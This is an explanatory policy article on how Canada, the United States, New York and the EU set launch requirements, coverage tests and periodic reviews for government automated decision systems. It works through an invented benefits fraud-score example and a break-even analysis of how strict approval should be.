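# Requirements for launching government automated decision systems, and the periodic reviews that decide whether they stay in use

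## Government decision systems: the choice to start and the choice to continue

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or produces an assessment that an official uses to make one. Governments use these systems to award benefits, process visa applications, pick premises for inspection and choose whom to investigate for fraud. Some jurisdictions now require an agency to meet set conditions, or launch requirements, before using a system on real cases. The agency must also reassess the system later and decide whether to keep using it.

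### Rules, models and advice

The software can be very simple. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", which includes a list of rules as well as a neural network. In a rules-based system, officials write the rules themselves, such as one that flags any claim where the declared rent is more than twice the local average. With machine learning, they supply past cases, perhaps several thousand closed investigations, and a training procedure finds which combinations of facts were associated with fraud. Anyone can read and dispute a written rule, but an agency usually has to test a trained model to learn how it behaves.

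Governments disagree about which systems count as automated decision systems. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes software that only performs calculations or applies criteria straight from legislation, such as a minimum age of 18. The United States excludes more. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum to federal agencies from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), leaves out any system whose behaviour comes only from rules that people wrote. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) points out that the memorandum still covers simple statistical models, such as the logistic regressions that the Department of Veterans Affairs uses to sort patients by risk. A points table that staff drew up by hand could therefore fall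 under the Canadian directive but not the American memorandum. The American exclusion is hard to defend on grounds of harm, since Australia's Robodebt scheme used little more than income averaging to raise unlawful debts against welfare recipients.

Some systems make decisions themselves, while others give a score, summary or recommendation to an official who decides. The Canadian guide treats both as automation, full or partial, even where an officer makes the final decision. The American test is narrower, because the main federal safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety. Human oversight does not by itself take a system out of that category, but a system whose output is only a minor consideration can fall outside it.

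Governments can differ on whether their rules for automated systems cover hiring tools. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the US federal human resources agency, took the view that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category that needs extra risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The Canadian guide lists, among the uses its directive covers, a tool that screens résumés to choose candidates for interview.

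### A fraud score, from proposal to retirement

In this invented example, a benefits agency handles 100,000 claims a year and has enough investigators to examine 5,000. Officers currently choose the 5,000 from tips and hunches, and they find fraud in 500. A random audit has shown that about 2,000 of the 100,000 claims are fraudulent, so about three-quarters of the fraud goes undetected. The agency wants software to score every claim so that investigators can examine the 5,000 with the highest scores. Under the Canadian guide, this software is clearly an automated decision system, because launching an investigation into someone's conduct is an administrative decision and a score about a client is an assessment that supports it.

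At the proposal stage, the agency explains what the score is for, what data it needs and what it would replace. The existing process, here the officers' own selection, is the baseline for every later comparison. Objections are easiest to address at this point, and the Canadian directive requires departments to consult their lawyers from the concept stage.

The agency next tests the score on past claims, so the test affects no claimant. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 highest-scoring claims are fraudulent, twice as many as the officers found, and the other 4,000 belong to honest claimants. There are 98,000 honest claimants, so the false positive rate, the share of honest claimants who are flagged, is 4,000 / 98,000, or about 4.1%. The officers' rate is 4,500 / 98,000, or about 4.6%. The score does better on both measures, but the reliability of this result depends on the test cases. If the agency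 knows the truth only about claims that officers chose to investigate, it has tested the score on an unusual set of people. If a vendor refuses to show the agency the model, OMB tells agencies to query the system and observe its outputs, or to give the vendor evaluation data and get the results back.

In a pilot, the agency uses the score on live claims at a small scale, perhaps in one regional office for three months. In Canada, a pilot counts as real use, and the directive applies, as soon as its outputs contribute to decisions about some clients. In the United States, OMB exempts pilots from its minimum safeguards if they are limited in scale and duration and certified by the agency's Chief AI Officer, who oversees its use of AI. The agency must still apply the safeguards where practicable, and people should be able to opt out "when possible". An opt-out would undermine a fraud score,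 because the people committing fraud would be the first to use it. An American agency would probably conclude that opting out was not possible, and honest claimants would then be in the pilot without having agreed to it.

After launch, the agency monitors the score by measuring, continuously or at short intervals, how many flagged claims prove fraudulent and who the flagged claimants are. Because investigators now open mostly high-scoring claims, the agency learns almost nothing about fraud among low-scoring ones unless it also investigates some claims at random.

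Agencies may also extend a system to new uses. If the agency built the score for housing benefit and wants to use it on disability claims, that is a material change, meaning one large enough to require a new assessment. The Canadian guide's examples include a change in the affected client population and use for a different service. Security patches do not count, nor does retraining that leaves the system's functioning largely unchanged.

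The periodic review is a scheduled reassessment that ends in a decision to continue, change or stop using the system. It normally involves revalidation, which tests on recent cases whether the score still predicts fraud as well as it did when the agency approved it. Before retiring the system, the agency needs officers who can still choose cases without the score, and it has to decide what happens to investigations that the score triggered. OMB requires agencies to have a plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that is not performing at an appropriate level.

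### What each permission can get wrong

Most of what matters in this life cycle depends on two decisions: permission to start, at launch, and permission to continue, at each review.

An agency that wrongly approves a new system exposes honest claimants to interviews, demands for documents and perhaps suspended payments. Wrongly refusing approval keeps the old process in place, which in the example bothers 500 more honest people a year and finds half as much fraud. Refusal can therefore harm people too, even though it looks cautious, and nobody records that harm as the result of a decision. OMB's required assessment, however, covers the effects of not using AI as well as those of using it.

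The evidence at this point is a forecast, and the agency needs to forecast more than accuracy. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability*, a study of impact assessment across several fields, describes a "specification dilemma" in which a system can do harm either by failing to work as specified or by working exactly as specified. A fraud score with excellent test results might still frighten eligible people out of applying, which no error rate would show.

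When an agency decides whether to keep a system, it has real outcomes to look at, but it has also moved officers to other work and signed a contract. The system now keeps running unless someone stops it, whereas it needed approval to launch. Suppose that in the third year the score finds 550 fraudulent claims instead of 1,000. That is barely better than the 500 the officers once found without it, so an agency that renews the system may be paying for very little. But if fraud has become harder to spot, the officers might now find only 300, and stopping could also be a mistake. The fair comparison is with what officers would find today without the score, which the agency may not know after three years of using it.

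Sometimes an agency makes both decisions out of public view. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) describes how the data analysis company Palantir gave its platform to the New Orleans police for free, which made the arrangement less visible to the city council than a purchase would have been. After journalists revealed it, the mayor's office let the contract expire.

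### Where the impact assessment comes from

An impact assessment usually informs both permissions. The agency examines and documents a system's purpose, likely effects and safeguards before launch, and updates the assessment later. The practice comes from environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study how a proposed action would affect the "quality of the human environment" and to report the findings in an environmental impact statement. Reisman and colleagues accept that this requirement has by no means solved environmental degradation, but they note that observers credit it with making agencies more sensitive to environmental values and with informing the public. European data protection law similarly requires an organisation to consult the data protection authority if it judges its processing of personal data to be high-risk.

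Andrew Selbst proposed algorithmic impact statements for predictive policing in 2017. In April 2018 Reisman and colleagues, writing for the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, extended the idea to all public agencies. Under their scheme an agency publishes its definition of an automated decision system and a list of the systems it has or wants. It assesses each system for inaccuracy, bias and harm, and plans how to give outside researchers access. The public comments on all this and can challenge an inadequate assessment. The agency renews the assessment on a regular schedule, and Reisman and colleagues suggest every two years. The first assessment comes before the agency acquires a system, because the public and elected officials have much less room to object after the agency has signed a contract.

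The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* dates the drafting of Canada's directive from October 2017 and its launch to March 4, 2019. Drafting began six months before the AI Now report, so the directive did not simply grow out of that report's proposal. New systems had to comply from April 2020. Before a system goes into production, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The assessment assigns one of four impact levels, which determine the other requirements.

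Of the two, the directive also provides for less public involvement. Its 2023 text has no comment period, and it gives people no way to contest the assessment, though they can contest a decision about themselves. It also doesn't require the assessment before purchase, so a department could finish it after signing the contract. The paper *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* describes the Canadian version as "checklist-style". However, the Canadian government actually adopted its version and made it binding on most federal departments.

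Any such assessment also depends on what the agency chooses to measure. Data & Society distinguishes an impact, which an assessor defines and measures, from the harm a person suffers. If a hiring algorithm has different error rates for men and women, that difference is an impact, and the harm is being unfairly excluded from the job. For the fraud score, an agency could precisely report a higher false positive rate among claimants born abroad, which is an impact, without ever finding out that a claimant had gone two months without rent money, which is the harm.

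### Legal forms and who can enforce them

The legal form of these requirements determines who can enforce them against an agency. A legislature can write the requirements into a statute, which courts can enforce if someone has the right to sue. A European Union regulation is directly binding law in every member state, and national authorities and courts enforce it.

A central-government directive operates within the executive branch. In Canada, the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee in charge of government administration, issues the directive and can respond to non-compliance with any measure the Financial Administration Act allows. The directive does not cover some bodies, including the Canada Revenue Agency.

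OMB's memorandum is also internal to government. Friedler and Selbst describe it as binding guidance that Congress, in two statutes, directed OMB to produce. Each agency's Chief AI Officer oversees compliance and reports to OMB, and an agency must stop any high-impact use that does not meet the minimum practices. But the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant wrongly flagged by a fraud score in the United States would have to find some other law to sue under.

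Federal rules on automated decision systems, set by memorandum, have lasted better than New York's, set by statute. OMB replaced its March 2024 memorandum after about a year, under a new president, but Friedler and Selbst find that most of the governance structure survived. New York's Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government (LOADinG) Act, as the governor signed it in December 2024, required an impact assessment before launch and another at least every two years, according to Biometric Update's *New York governor signs legislation addressing AI consumer data protection*. She signed amendments to it on February 14, 2025, according to Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended*. JD Supra's *New York Governor Signs Four AI-Related Bills; Vetoes Health Data Privacy Bill* describes the Act as "significantly narrowed". State law now provides for a yearly public inventory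 of automated decision-making tools, according to Public.Law's copy of section 103-F of the technology law, but an inventory only discloses that a system exists and gives nobody the power to refuse it.

The table lists the main instruments. Agencies had until the deadline in the American row to apply the safeguards or stop using the system. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that several agencies missed the deadline.

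| Instrument | Jurisdiction | Legal form | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Canada (federal) | Central-government directive | In force; last amended June 2025 |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | United States (federal) | Budget-office memorandum | In force since April 2025; compliance deadline April 3, 2026 |
| LOADinG Act | New York State | Statute | In force in narrowed form |
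| General Data Protection Regulation | European Union, including the Netherlands | Regulation | In force; applies since May 2018 |
| AI Act | European Union, including the Netherlands | Regulation | In force since August 2024; duties apply in stages |

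## How strict the launch requirements should be

The strictness of launch requirements depends on what an agency must show, how strong the evidence must be, who judges it and what happens if the requirements aren't met. Evidence before launch is only a forecast, so choosing how strict to be largely means choosing how confident the agency must be in that forecast.

### The break-even probability

Call a system good if it would leave people better off than the existing process does, and bad if it would leave them worse off. Let p be the probability that the system is good, G the total gain if it is, and L the total loss if it is bad. On average, launching does more good than harm when

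pG > (1 − p)L, which is the same as p > L / (L + G).

For example, a system planned to run for five years might produce a gain of 2 a year if it is good and a loss of 8 a year if it is bad. The units could be millions of dollars, with harm to claimants converted into money as well as possible. If nobody reviews the system after launch, it runs for all five years either way. The total gain G is then 10 and the total loss L is 40, so p, the probability that the system is good, must exceed 40/50, or 0.80, to justify launching it.

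G and L are both differences from the baseline, so the fraud score's 4,000 false alarms a year must be compared with the officers' 4,500. This comparison already accounts for the common objection that human decisions may be worse, because a poor existing process raises G and lowers L. An agency that counts only the software's errors will make its launch requirements too strict.

The rule also adds together gains and losses that fall on different people. Taxpayers receive much of the gain from a fraud score, while wrongly accused claimants bear much of the loss. Counting the claimants' losses double would raise L to 80 and the bar to 0.89. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) treats a regulator's extra concern for consumers over company profits as a bias that produces too much caution. That view is less persuasive when the people at risk never chose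 the product.

### Four reasons for a high bar

The argument for strict requirements is that people cannot opt out of the state's decisions, software repeats its errors across every case it handles, and the people harmed are often those least able to contest a decision. Agencies also find it hard to remove a system once they have adopted it. Corrections after launch will therefore come late and miss many of the victims, so an agency should have to meet a high standard of proof before launch. AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls for safeguards comparable to those in nuclear power and aviation.

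A customer rejected by one bank's software can try another bank, but a claimant has only one benefits agency. This is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the agency. However, claimants can't avoid the agency's delays either. Someone who has waited eight months for a disability decision cannot take the claim to a faster office, so if a good system would have halved the wait, refusing to launch it harms that person. The lack of an alternative therefore increases both G and L, and if it doubles both, the ratio L / (L + G) does not change.

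The same arithmetic applies to scale, since a system that handles a million cases can do a thousand times the harm, and a thousand times the good, of one that handles a thousand. Testing is better value for the larger system, because a test costs about the same for either. Scale can also raise L, because errors can fall repeatedly on the same people. A claimant whom one officer misjudges may get a better officer next year, but software can misjudge the same household at every renewal, and losing four payments in a row can do more damage than four households losing one each. However, once somebody notices the error, one correction to the software fixes every later case.

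A decision is less likely to be challenged when the people it affects cannot contest it. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares rules that apply before any harm with liability in court afterwards. The choice between them depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each method costs to administer. Lawsuits matter because, in the model from *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), an organisation spends on care only as long as the spending reduces the damages it expects to pay. If wrongly suspending a benefit does $10,000 of harm and one victim in twenty sues successfully, the agency expects to pay $500 per mistake, and its incentive to prevent the mistake is a twentieth of what it should be.

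When lawsuits are likely and defendants can pay, Shavell finds that the regulator can set a lower standard, because liability also encourages care. When lawsuits are rare enough, the best standard is as high as it would be without liability. Governments can usually pay, so for them liability is weak mainly where lawsuits are unlikely. Liability also complicates the use of aviation as a model. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, class aircraft certification as lenient and give liability an important role in keeping aircraft safe. A benefits agency that copied only the certification would lack much of the protection that aviation has.

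Still, poor claimants seldom contest an officer's decision either, so the lack of appeals hides faults in both the old process and the new one. That is a clearer reason to require random audits of both than to refuse the software.

### The drug regulator as a model

Andrew Tutt, a lawyer, argues in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) that liability is a weak safeguard because courts would respond too slowly to software whose harms are hard to trace, especially small harms that accumulate over years and grave ones that happen rarely. He proposes a federal agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which would have to approve certain complex and dangerous algorithms before anyone could sell them. Developers would have to prove that their products met a numerical performance standard. For example, the developer of a tool for screening job applicants would have to show with 95% confidence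 that it did not underrepresent any protected group by more than 20%. The agency could also approve a product for limited use, such as a driving system for highways only.

Tutt relies mainly on history to answer the objection that regulation stifles useful products. In 1937 a company sold an antibacterial medicine dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison, without testing it for toxicity. More than a hundred people died, most of them children, and in 1938 Congress authorised the FDA to review drugs before sale. In the early 1960s the FDA's delay in approving thalidomide spared most American families the birth defects that the drug caused elsewhere. Tutt would rather set up the agency for algorithms before they cause similar disasters.

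These cases show that review before sale can prevent terrible harm, but not how strict that review should be, because a history of disasters leaves out the people who suffered while a useful drug waited for approval. Tutt would also let an agency exempt software that follows predetermined instructions, reasoning that its behaviour is predictable. Robodebt's income averaging could have escaped review under that exemption.

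### Useful tools that never launch

Approval procedures cost money, and much of the cost is fixed. If p is 0.85 and nobody will review the five-year system, launching it is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 40 = 2.5 on average. An approval process that costs 1 leaves most of that value. For a tool with a tenth of the stakes, launching is worth only 0.25, so the same process would cost more than the tool is worth, even though the tool is just as likely to be good. Shavell finds a related problem with uniform standards, which a regulator who cannot see each party's circumstances sets for the average risk. Low-risk parties then take more care than is worthwhile, and high-risk parties take too little.

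The Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act* argues that the public loses a great deal from restrictions. It cites a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 14%, and a trial in which 20,000 British civil servants reported saving 26 minutes a day. However, the Institute mainly objects to New York's ban on transferring public employees' existing duties to AI, which remains in force even though the state has twice repealed its requirement for impact assessments. Its figures also come mostly from tools that help staff write, search and answer questions. Few launch requirements for automated decision systems would apply to such tools, so the figures are weak evidence of what is lost when an agency has to test a fraud score.

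The model by Henry and colleagues gives a more direct reason for leniency. In it, a company pays for its own testing but receives only part of the benefit if its product turns out well. When the rest of society would gain a lot, a strict approval standard makes the company give up testing too early, and the best policy is to approve and withdraw more leniently than an ideal planner would. An agency whose staff gain little from claimants' shorter waits may also give up testing too early under a strict standard. But this policy depends on the regulator continuing to learn after launch and withdrawing the product after enough bad news.

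### How much a review can replace

A periodic review allows less strict launch requirements because it reduces L, the loss from a bad system. In the five-year example, a good system still gains 10, while the loss from a bad one depends on when it stops.

| What happens to a bad system | Expected loss L | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews it, and it runs for five years | 40 | 0.80 |
| Review always stops it after year one | 8 | 0.44 |
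| Review stops it after year one half the time; otherwise it runs for five years | 24 | 0.71 |
| Review always stops it, but only after year three | 24 | 0.71 |

With a perfect review after one year, an agency could launch a system that is slightly more likely to be bad than good. A review that catches only half of bad systems removes most of that freedom, because the systems it misses do five times as much damage as the ones it catches. Repeating this review every year would lower the required probability that a system is good to 0.61, if each review had an independent one-in-two chance of catching the problem. In practice, a review that misses a fault in the first year may well miss it again for the same reason.

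Reviews can also stop good systems by mistake. If the otherwise perfect review wrongly ended one good system in five after its first year, G would fall from 10 to 8.4 and the bar would rise from 0.44 to 0.49. That is a small loss in this example, since the harm from a bad year is four times the benefit of a good one.

It therefore matters how often reviews actually stop systems, and an agency that assumes the best case will launch too many. An agency may also have less reason to look for problems before launch if it can keep running a system whenever a review is inconclusive. Figueroa and colleagues study a similar case, in which a company can investigate its product's possible harm before launch, at the expense of development. If the regulator lets products stay on the market while the harm is unknown, finding the harm only gets the company fined, so it doesn't look. Requiring adequate evidence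 to keep a system running would change that incentive, but it would also end some good systems that nobody had managed to evaluate.

### Lost homes and costly exits

The examples so far assumed that the harm stops when the system does. Suppose instead that a bad system wrongly cuts off housing benefit and that most of the damage comes in the first year, when families fall behind on rent and lose their homes. The total loss over five years is still 40, but 32 of it falls in year one and 2 in each later year. Without review, the bar is still 0.80. A perfect review after year one lowers it only to 32/42, or 0.76, compared with 0.44 when the harm was spread evenly. The review helps so little because the agency can restore the benefit but usually cannot give families their homes back.

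An earlier review would help only if it came before the evictions. To prevent this kind of harm, the agency has to rely on evidence gathered before launch or on a safeguard within each case, such as continuing to pay while an officer checks the decision.

Removing a system can also be expensive. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) compares blocking an activity in advance with allowing it, learning from it and perhaps undoing it. Ottaviani and Wickelgren find that if the activity looks harmful on average, the regulator should block it only when the cost of undoing it exceeds some threshold. In the five-year example with evenly spread harm, take a system with p = 0.6 and a perfect review after year one. Launching is worth 6 − 3.2 = 2.8 before any cost of removal. The system has a 40% chance of being bad, so launching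 stops being worthwhile once removal costs more than 7. If removal costs more than 32, the agency would do better to leave a bad system running for its last four years.

The harder a system is to remove, the stronger the case for strict launch requirements, and an agency can partly control how hard removal is. It can keep officers trained in the old process and avoid contracts with heavy exit fees. Vendors, however, have an interest in making removal harder. Ottaviani and Wickelgren show that companies may deliberately make an activity costlier to undo, and suggest that Facebook's integration of its platform with WhatsApp's made a break-up more expensive. When companies can do this, the case for relying on later review is weaker.

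### Waiting to learn, and learning by launching

Even a system that meets the launch requirements may not be worth launching yet. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop a piece of land now or wait until more is known about its value. Development is irreversible, while waiting keeps both choices open, so an analyst who calculates with today's averages will undervalue waiting. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes the missing value as E[max] − max[E]. This is the average result of choosing after the facts are known minus the best result of choosing on averages alone, and it is never negative.

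In the five-year example with p = 0.85 and no later review, launching now is worth 2.5. Suppose the agency could instead run a free, conclusive one-year test, then use the system for the remaining four years only if it was good. Waiting for the test would be worth 0.85 × 8 = 6.8. Launching immediately without later review would then make sense only if p exceeded 0.95.

With a perfect review after year one, launching immediately is worth 7.3, more than waiting. That advantage disappears if p falls to 0.80. Below that, the year of harm an agency risks by launching outweighs the year of gains it gives up by waiting. The 0.44 threshold therefore applies only when the agency cannot learn the same things without using the system on real people.

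Some information can be learned only by using a system. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) distinguishes information that arrives independently of a project from information that only the project can produce. Biologists can study a forest's plants without felling it, but an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to learn whether there is oil. When only use can produce the information, the case for some use is stronger, and the next question is how much use is needed. For a fraud score, past cases and random audits can reveal the error rates before launch, but they can't show whether frightened claimants will stop applying. A pilot in one office might show this, and if it gives most of the answer, there is little reason to begin with the whole country.

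The OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that delay gains nothing if it cannot reduce ignorance. For example, an agency that postpones a launch for a year without running a test only delays the system's benefits.

### Follow-up studies in accelerated drug approval

In 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created accelerated approval, which lets companies sell drugs for serious and life-threatening diseases before proving that the drugs help patients. A company can rely on an indirect measure, such as the share of patients whose cancer responds, if the FDA thinks the measure is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run confirmatory trials to find out whether patients do better. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (2025) credits the programme with speeding the arrival of treatments that are now essential,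 including pembrolizumab for melanoma and lung cancer.

The promised trials have often been late. In the US health department inspector general's review of 278 drugs approved between 1992 and December 2021, more than a third of the applications missed their original dates for confirmatory trials, according to RAPS's *OIG raises concerns about accelerated approval pathway*. Medical Economics adds that four companies were more than five years past their planned completion dates, and that common difficulties included advances in standard treatment and the ownership of drug applications. An agency reviewing its own software would face similar disruptions, such as a change in benefit law halfway through an evaluation.

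The delays were also longest for the drugs about which patients most needed an answer. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (2025) followed 102 approved uses of cancer drugs that eventually moved from accelerated to regular approval. Drugs with large benefits in their confirmatory trials tended to receive regular approval sooner, and those with low benefit or safety concerns at the start took longer. If automated decision systems follow the same pattern, the average delay understates the problem. If an agency reviewed its good systems after one year and its bad ones after three, the bar would still be 0.71, because only the delay for bad systems affects L. A missed review date should itself lower confidence in a system.

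Withdrawing an approval after a failed trial also took a long time. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (2026) describes the original American withdrawal process as lengthy and too constrained by legal provisions. A law signed in December 2022 created a faster procedure, which still allows companies to appeal. According to RAPS, the law also requires companies to report progress every six months and gives the FDA more power to ensure that confirmatory trials are under way before it approves a drug.

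Because of that last power, approval can depend on whether the later study has been prepared. Before giving the first claimant a fraud score, an agency could likewise fund the random audit, set its date and arrange to keep enough officers to take over.

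## Which systems are covered and how requirements rise with impact

An approval process that makes sense for a large fraud-scoring system can take more work than a small tool justifies. Governments therefore decide first which systems their rules cover, and then how much to require of each one.

### Three tests for coverage

Canada's directive applies to a system that makes "an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client". An administrative decision is one that an official makes under legal powers and that affects somebody's rights, privileges or interests. Under the Government of Canada's scope guide, the people protected include federal employees and non-Canadians living abroad. The words "related assessment" make the directive much broader than the earlier text (Government of Canada, 2021), which covered only software used "to recommend or make" a decision. The earlier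 text might not have covered a score that rated a claimant's risk without recommending anything, but the newer one does.

Under the American test, AI is high-impact only when its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. OMB lists fifteen categories in which it presumes AI to be high-impact, including detecting fraud against government services, deciding benefit claims and assessing foreign nationals who want to enter the country. However, the presumption applies only to AI that serves as a principal basis for what the agency does, so agencies must still settle the hardest question, which is whether a system's output plays that role. An official can also rebut the presumption by explaining in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer why a use does not meet the definition. The agency must publish a summary of each such determination, and the Chief AI Officer can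 reopen it at any time. The list may have little effect in practice. It includes pre-employment screening, yet the Office of Personnel Management considers that tools for evaluating job applicants probably fall outside the high-impact category.

The main obligations of the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" AI, and an annex lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including public benefits, law enforcement and migration. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which the Commission may still change after consultation, treat this list as exhaustive. Classification depends on the purpose intended by the provider, who is usually the system's developer. Adding a human reviewer does not take a system off the list because it does not change that purpose.

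For benefits, the list covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential assistance, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it. The Commission's draft excludes tax remission from this category because it is not a benefit as such, even when it supports people financially. Canada's directive does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency. A family supported through the tax system can therefore have less protection under both regimes than one paid by a benefits office.

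A provider can exempt a listed system that does not materially influence decisions. The system must meet one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate documents;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects departures from past patterns of decisions, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review;
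- it performs a preparatory task, such as looking up the relevant law.

The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies, but it must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. A market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, can overrule the provider and fine it for misclassifying a system to avoid the rules. The exemption never applies to profiling, which means automatically evaluating someone's personal characteristics, such as reliability or economic situation.

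None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives December 2, 2027 as the starting date for the listed uses. Legislators postponed the rules partly because the technical standards for compliance were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard by October 2026. Until then, an agency in the EU that launches a fraud score must follow data protection law and national rules, but not these requirements.

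### Four hard cases

Robodebt's central calculation is hard to classify under all three tests. Suppose a man earns $26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second half, when he claims unemployment benefit. Averaging spreads his income over 26 fortnights at $1,000 each, so he appears to have earned $13,000 while on benefit and to owe money, although he reported his income correctly.

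The Government of Canada's guide excludes software that automates calculations, but it includes rules that people developed from their own experience and judgment. The formula's division by 26 is a calculation, but its assumption that people earn evenly through the year is a judgment, unless legislation prescribes it. The formula should therefore fall under the directive, although a department that wanted to avoid the directive could argue that the formula only automates a calculation. OMB excludes the formula outright because people wrote the whole rule. The formula probably also falls outside the AI Act. *How to define an AI System under the AI Act*, a paper from CEDPO, a confederation of European data protection organisations, explains that an AI system must infer from its inputs how to generate its outputs, which a fixed formula does not do.

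The Canadian and EU rules more clearly cover a fraud score that an official may ignore. The Canadian directive covers any score that an officer sees while making a decision. The Commission's draft classes software that flags benefit applications for possible fraud as high-risk, even if a case handler then takes over. Its reason is that a flag can lead to extra scrutiny, delay or suspension. The provider could not exempt the score either, because scoring claimants for fraud is profiling.

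In the United States, the classification of a fraud score depends on which decision the agency considers. If the agency investigates the 5,000 highest-scoring claims, the score is a principal basis for opening those investigations. The decision to stop somebody's benefit comes later and rests on what the investigator finds. OMB's list names fraud detection separately from the adjudication of penalties, so it would be hard for an agency to justify calling its score a minor factor by considering only the later decision. Classification is harder if investigators see the score beside a tip-off and the claimant's history, and choose freely which claims to investigate. The agency would then need to know how often they would have chosen differently without the score, and it may have only their own accounts as evidence.

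General chatbots are even harder to classify because officers can use the same product in very different ways. One officer may decide to refuse a claim and then ask a chatbot to put the reasons into clear English. Another may paste in the file and ask for a refusal letter, leaving the chatbot to choose the reasons and perhaps the outcome. The Government of Canada's guide excludes drafting documents when this does not affect anyone's rights, but includes a chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action. A refusal letter falls between these examples. It is safer to assume the directive applies, because a claimant needs accurate reasons to appeal.

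European law would probably exempt a chatbot that only polished the officer's own reasons, because the officer had already completed the work. The Commission's draft treats a chatbot as high-risk if it answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular person's claim. A general chatbot is usually not high-risk when an agency buys it, because the seller did not intend it for benefit claims. But under the AI Act, an organisation that gives a general system a new, high-risk purpose is treated as its provider and takes on a provider's duties. In the United States, the chatbot becomes high-impact only if its output is a principal basis for the refusal. An agency whose officers all use the same chatbot may struggle to find out which of them use it for wording and which for decisions.

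The governments disagree most clearly about pilots on real people. Canada applies its directive once a pilot contributes to decisions about clients, while OMB exempts small, certified pilots. The European Union's *AI Act* excludes research and testing before a system enters service, but not testing in real-world conditions. Losing a month's benefit harms a claimant as much in a pilot as after launch, which favours the Canadian and European approach. The American exemption makes it easier to try a system on a few people first, but it protects them less, because they get a choice about taking part only when possible and the usual safeguards only where practicable.

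| Case | Canada | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income-averaging formula | Covered, unless legislation prescribes the rule | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Fraud score that investigators may ignore | Covered | High-impact if it is a principal basis for a decision | High-risk |
| Chatbot that polishes an officer's refusal | Probably covered | Not high-impact | Probably exempt |
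| Chatbot that chooses the reasons for refusal | Covered | High-impact if officers rely mainly on its output | High-risk |
| Small pilot on live claims | Covered | If certified, minimum safeguards apply only where practicable | Covered if the use is high-risk |

### Summaries, translations and divided systems

The tests also differ on software that prepares material for an official. Canada's covers software that summarises client information for an officer to use in determining eligibility. The Commission's draft exempts software that summarises medical reports for a healthcare benefit decision, provided that the case handler reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding. Case handlers may not do this in practice, because agencies buy such software to save people from reading the reports. Canada's approach fits the risk better, because if a two-page summary of a sixty-page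 file leaves out a diagnosis, the omission may decide the claim.

The rules on translation also differ. The Commission's draft exempts software that translates applications, on the grounds that translation is an unavoidable step and does not determine eligibility. OMB presumes translation is high-impact when it directly informs an agency's decision. A mistranslated date of separation could cost an applicant a single parent's allowance, so OMB's presumption seems wiser here.

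The European and Canadian approaches are more similar on sorting applications. In the Commission's draft, software that only works out which office should handle a claim is not high-risk, but software that ranks unemployment claims by priority is, because the ranking affects how long people wait. Canada covers sorting by complexity when a machine defines the criteria, but not sorting by age or province under rules set in legislation.

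An agency or vendor might also try to escape a test by dividing a system into parts. One component could extract facts from a claim, another could compare them with past cases, and a third could put the file in a queue, so that each looks like preparation. The Commission's draft assesses such components together if their joint output materially influences a decision about someone, and it treats AI agents that work together the same way. The Canadian guide similarly covers a system that makes any one decision in a series leading to the final one. The American test is easier to escape this way, because OMB accepts that AI can form part of a decision process in one of its listed categories without being a principal basis for the result. If five separate models each contribute a fifth of the information, an agency could argue that none of them is high-impact.

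### Security, testing and older systems

All three governments make exceptions for national security. OMB's memorandum does not cover AI that is part of a national security system. It also exempts intelligence agencies from the safeguards for high-impact AI, though it encourages them to follow them. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Canada excludes national security systems through a separate policy, but the Government of Canada's guide asks departments to comply with every requirement that would not harm national security. For instance, a department could keep a system's criteria secret and still test it for bias. Canada's approach is better than a complete exclusion, although compliance is largely voluntary.

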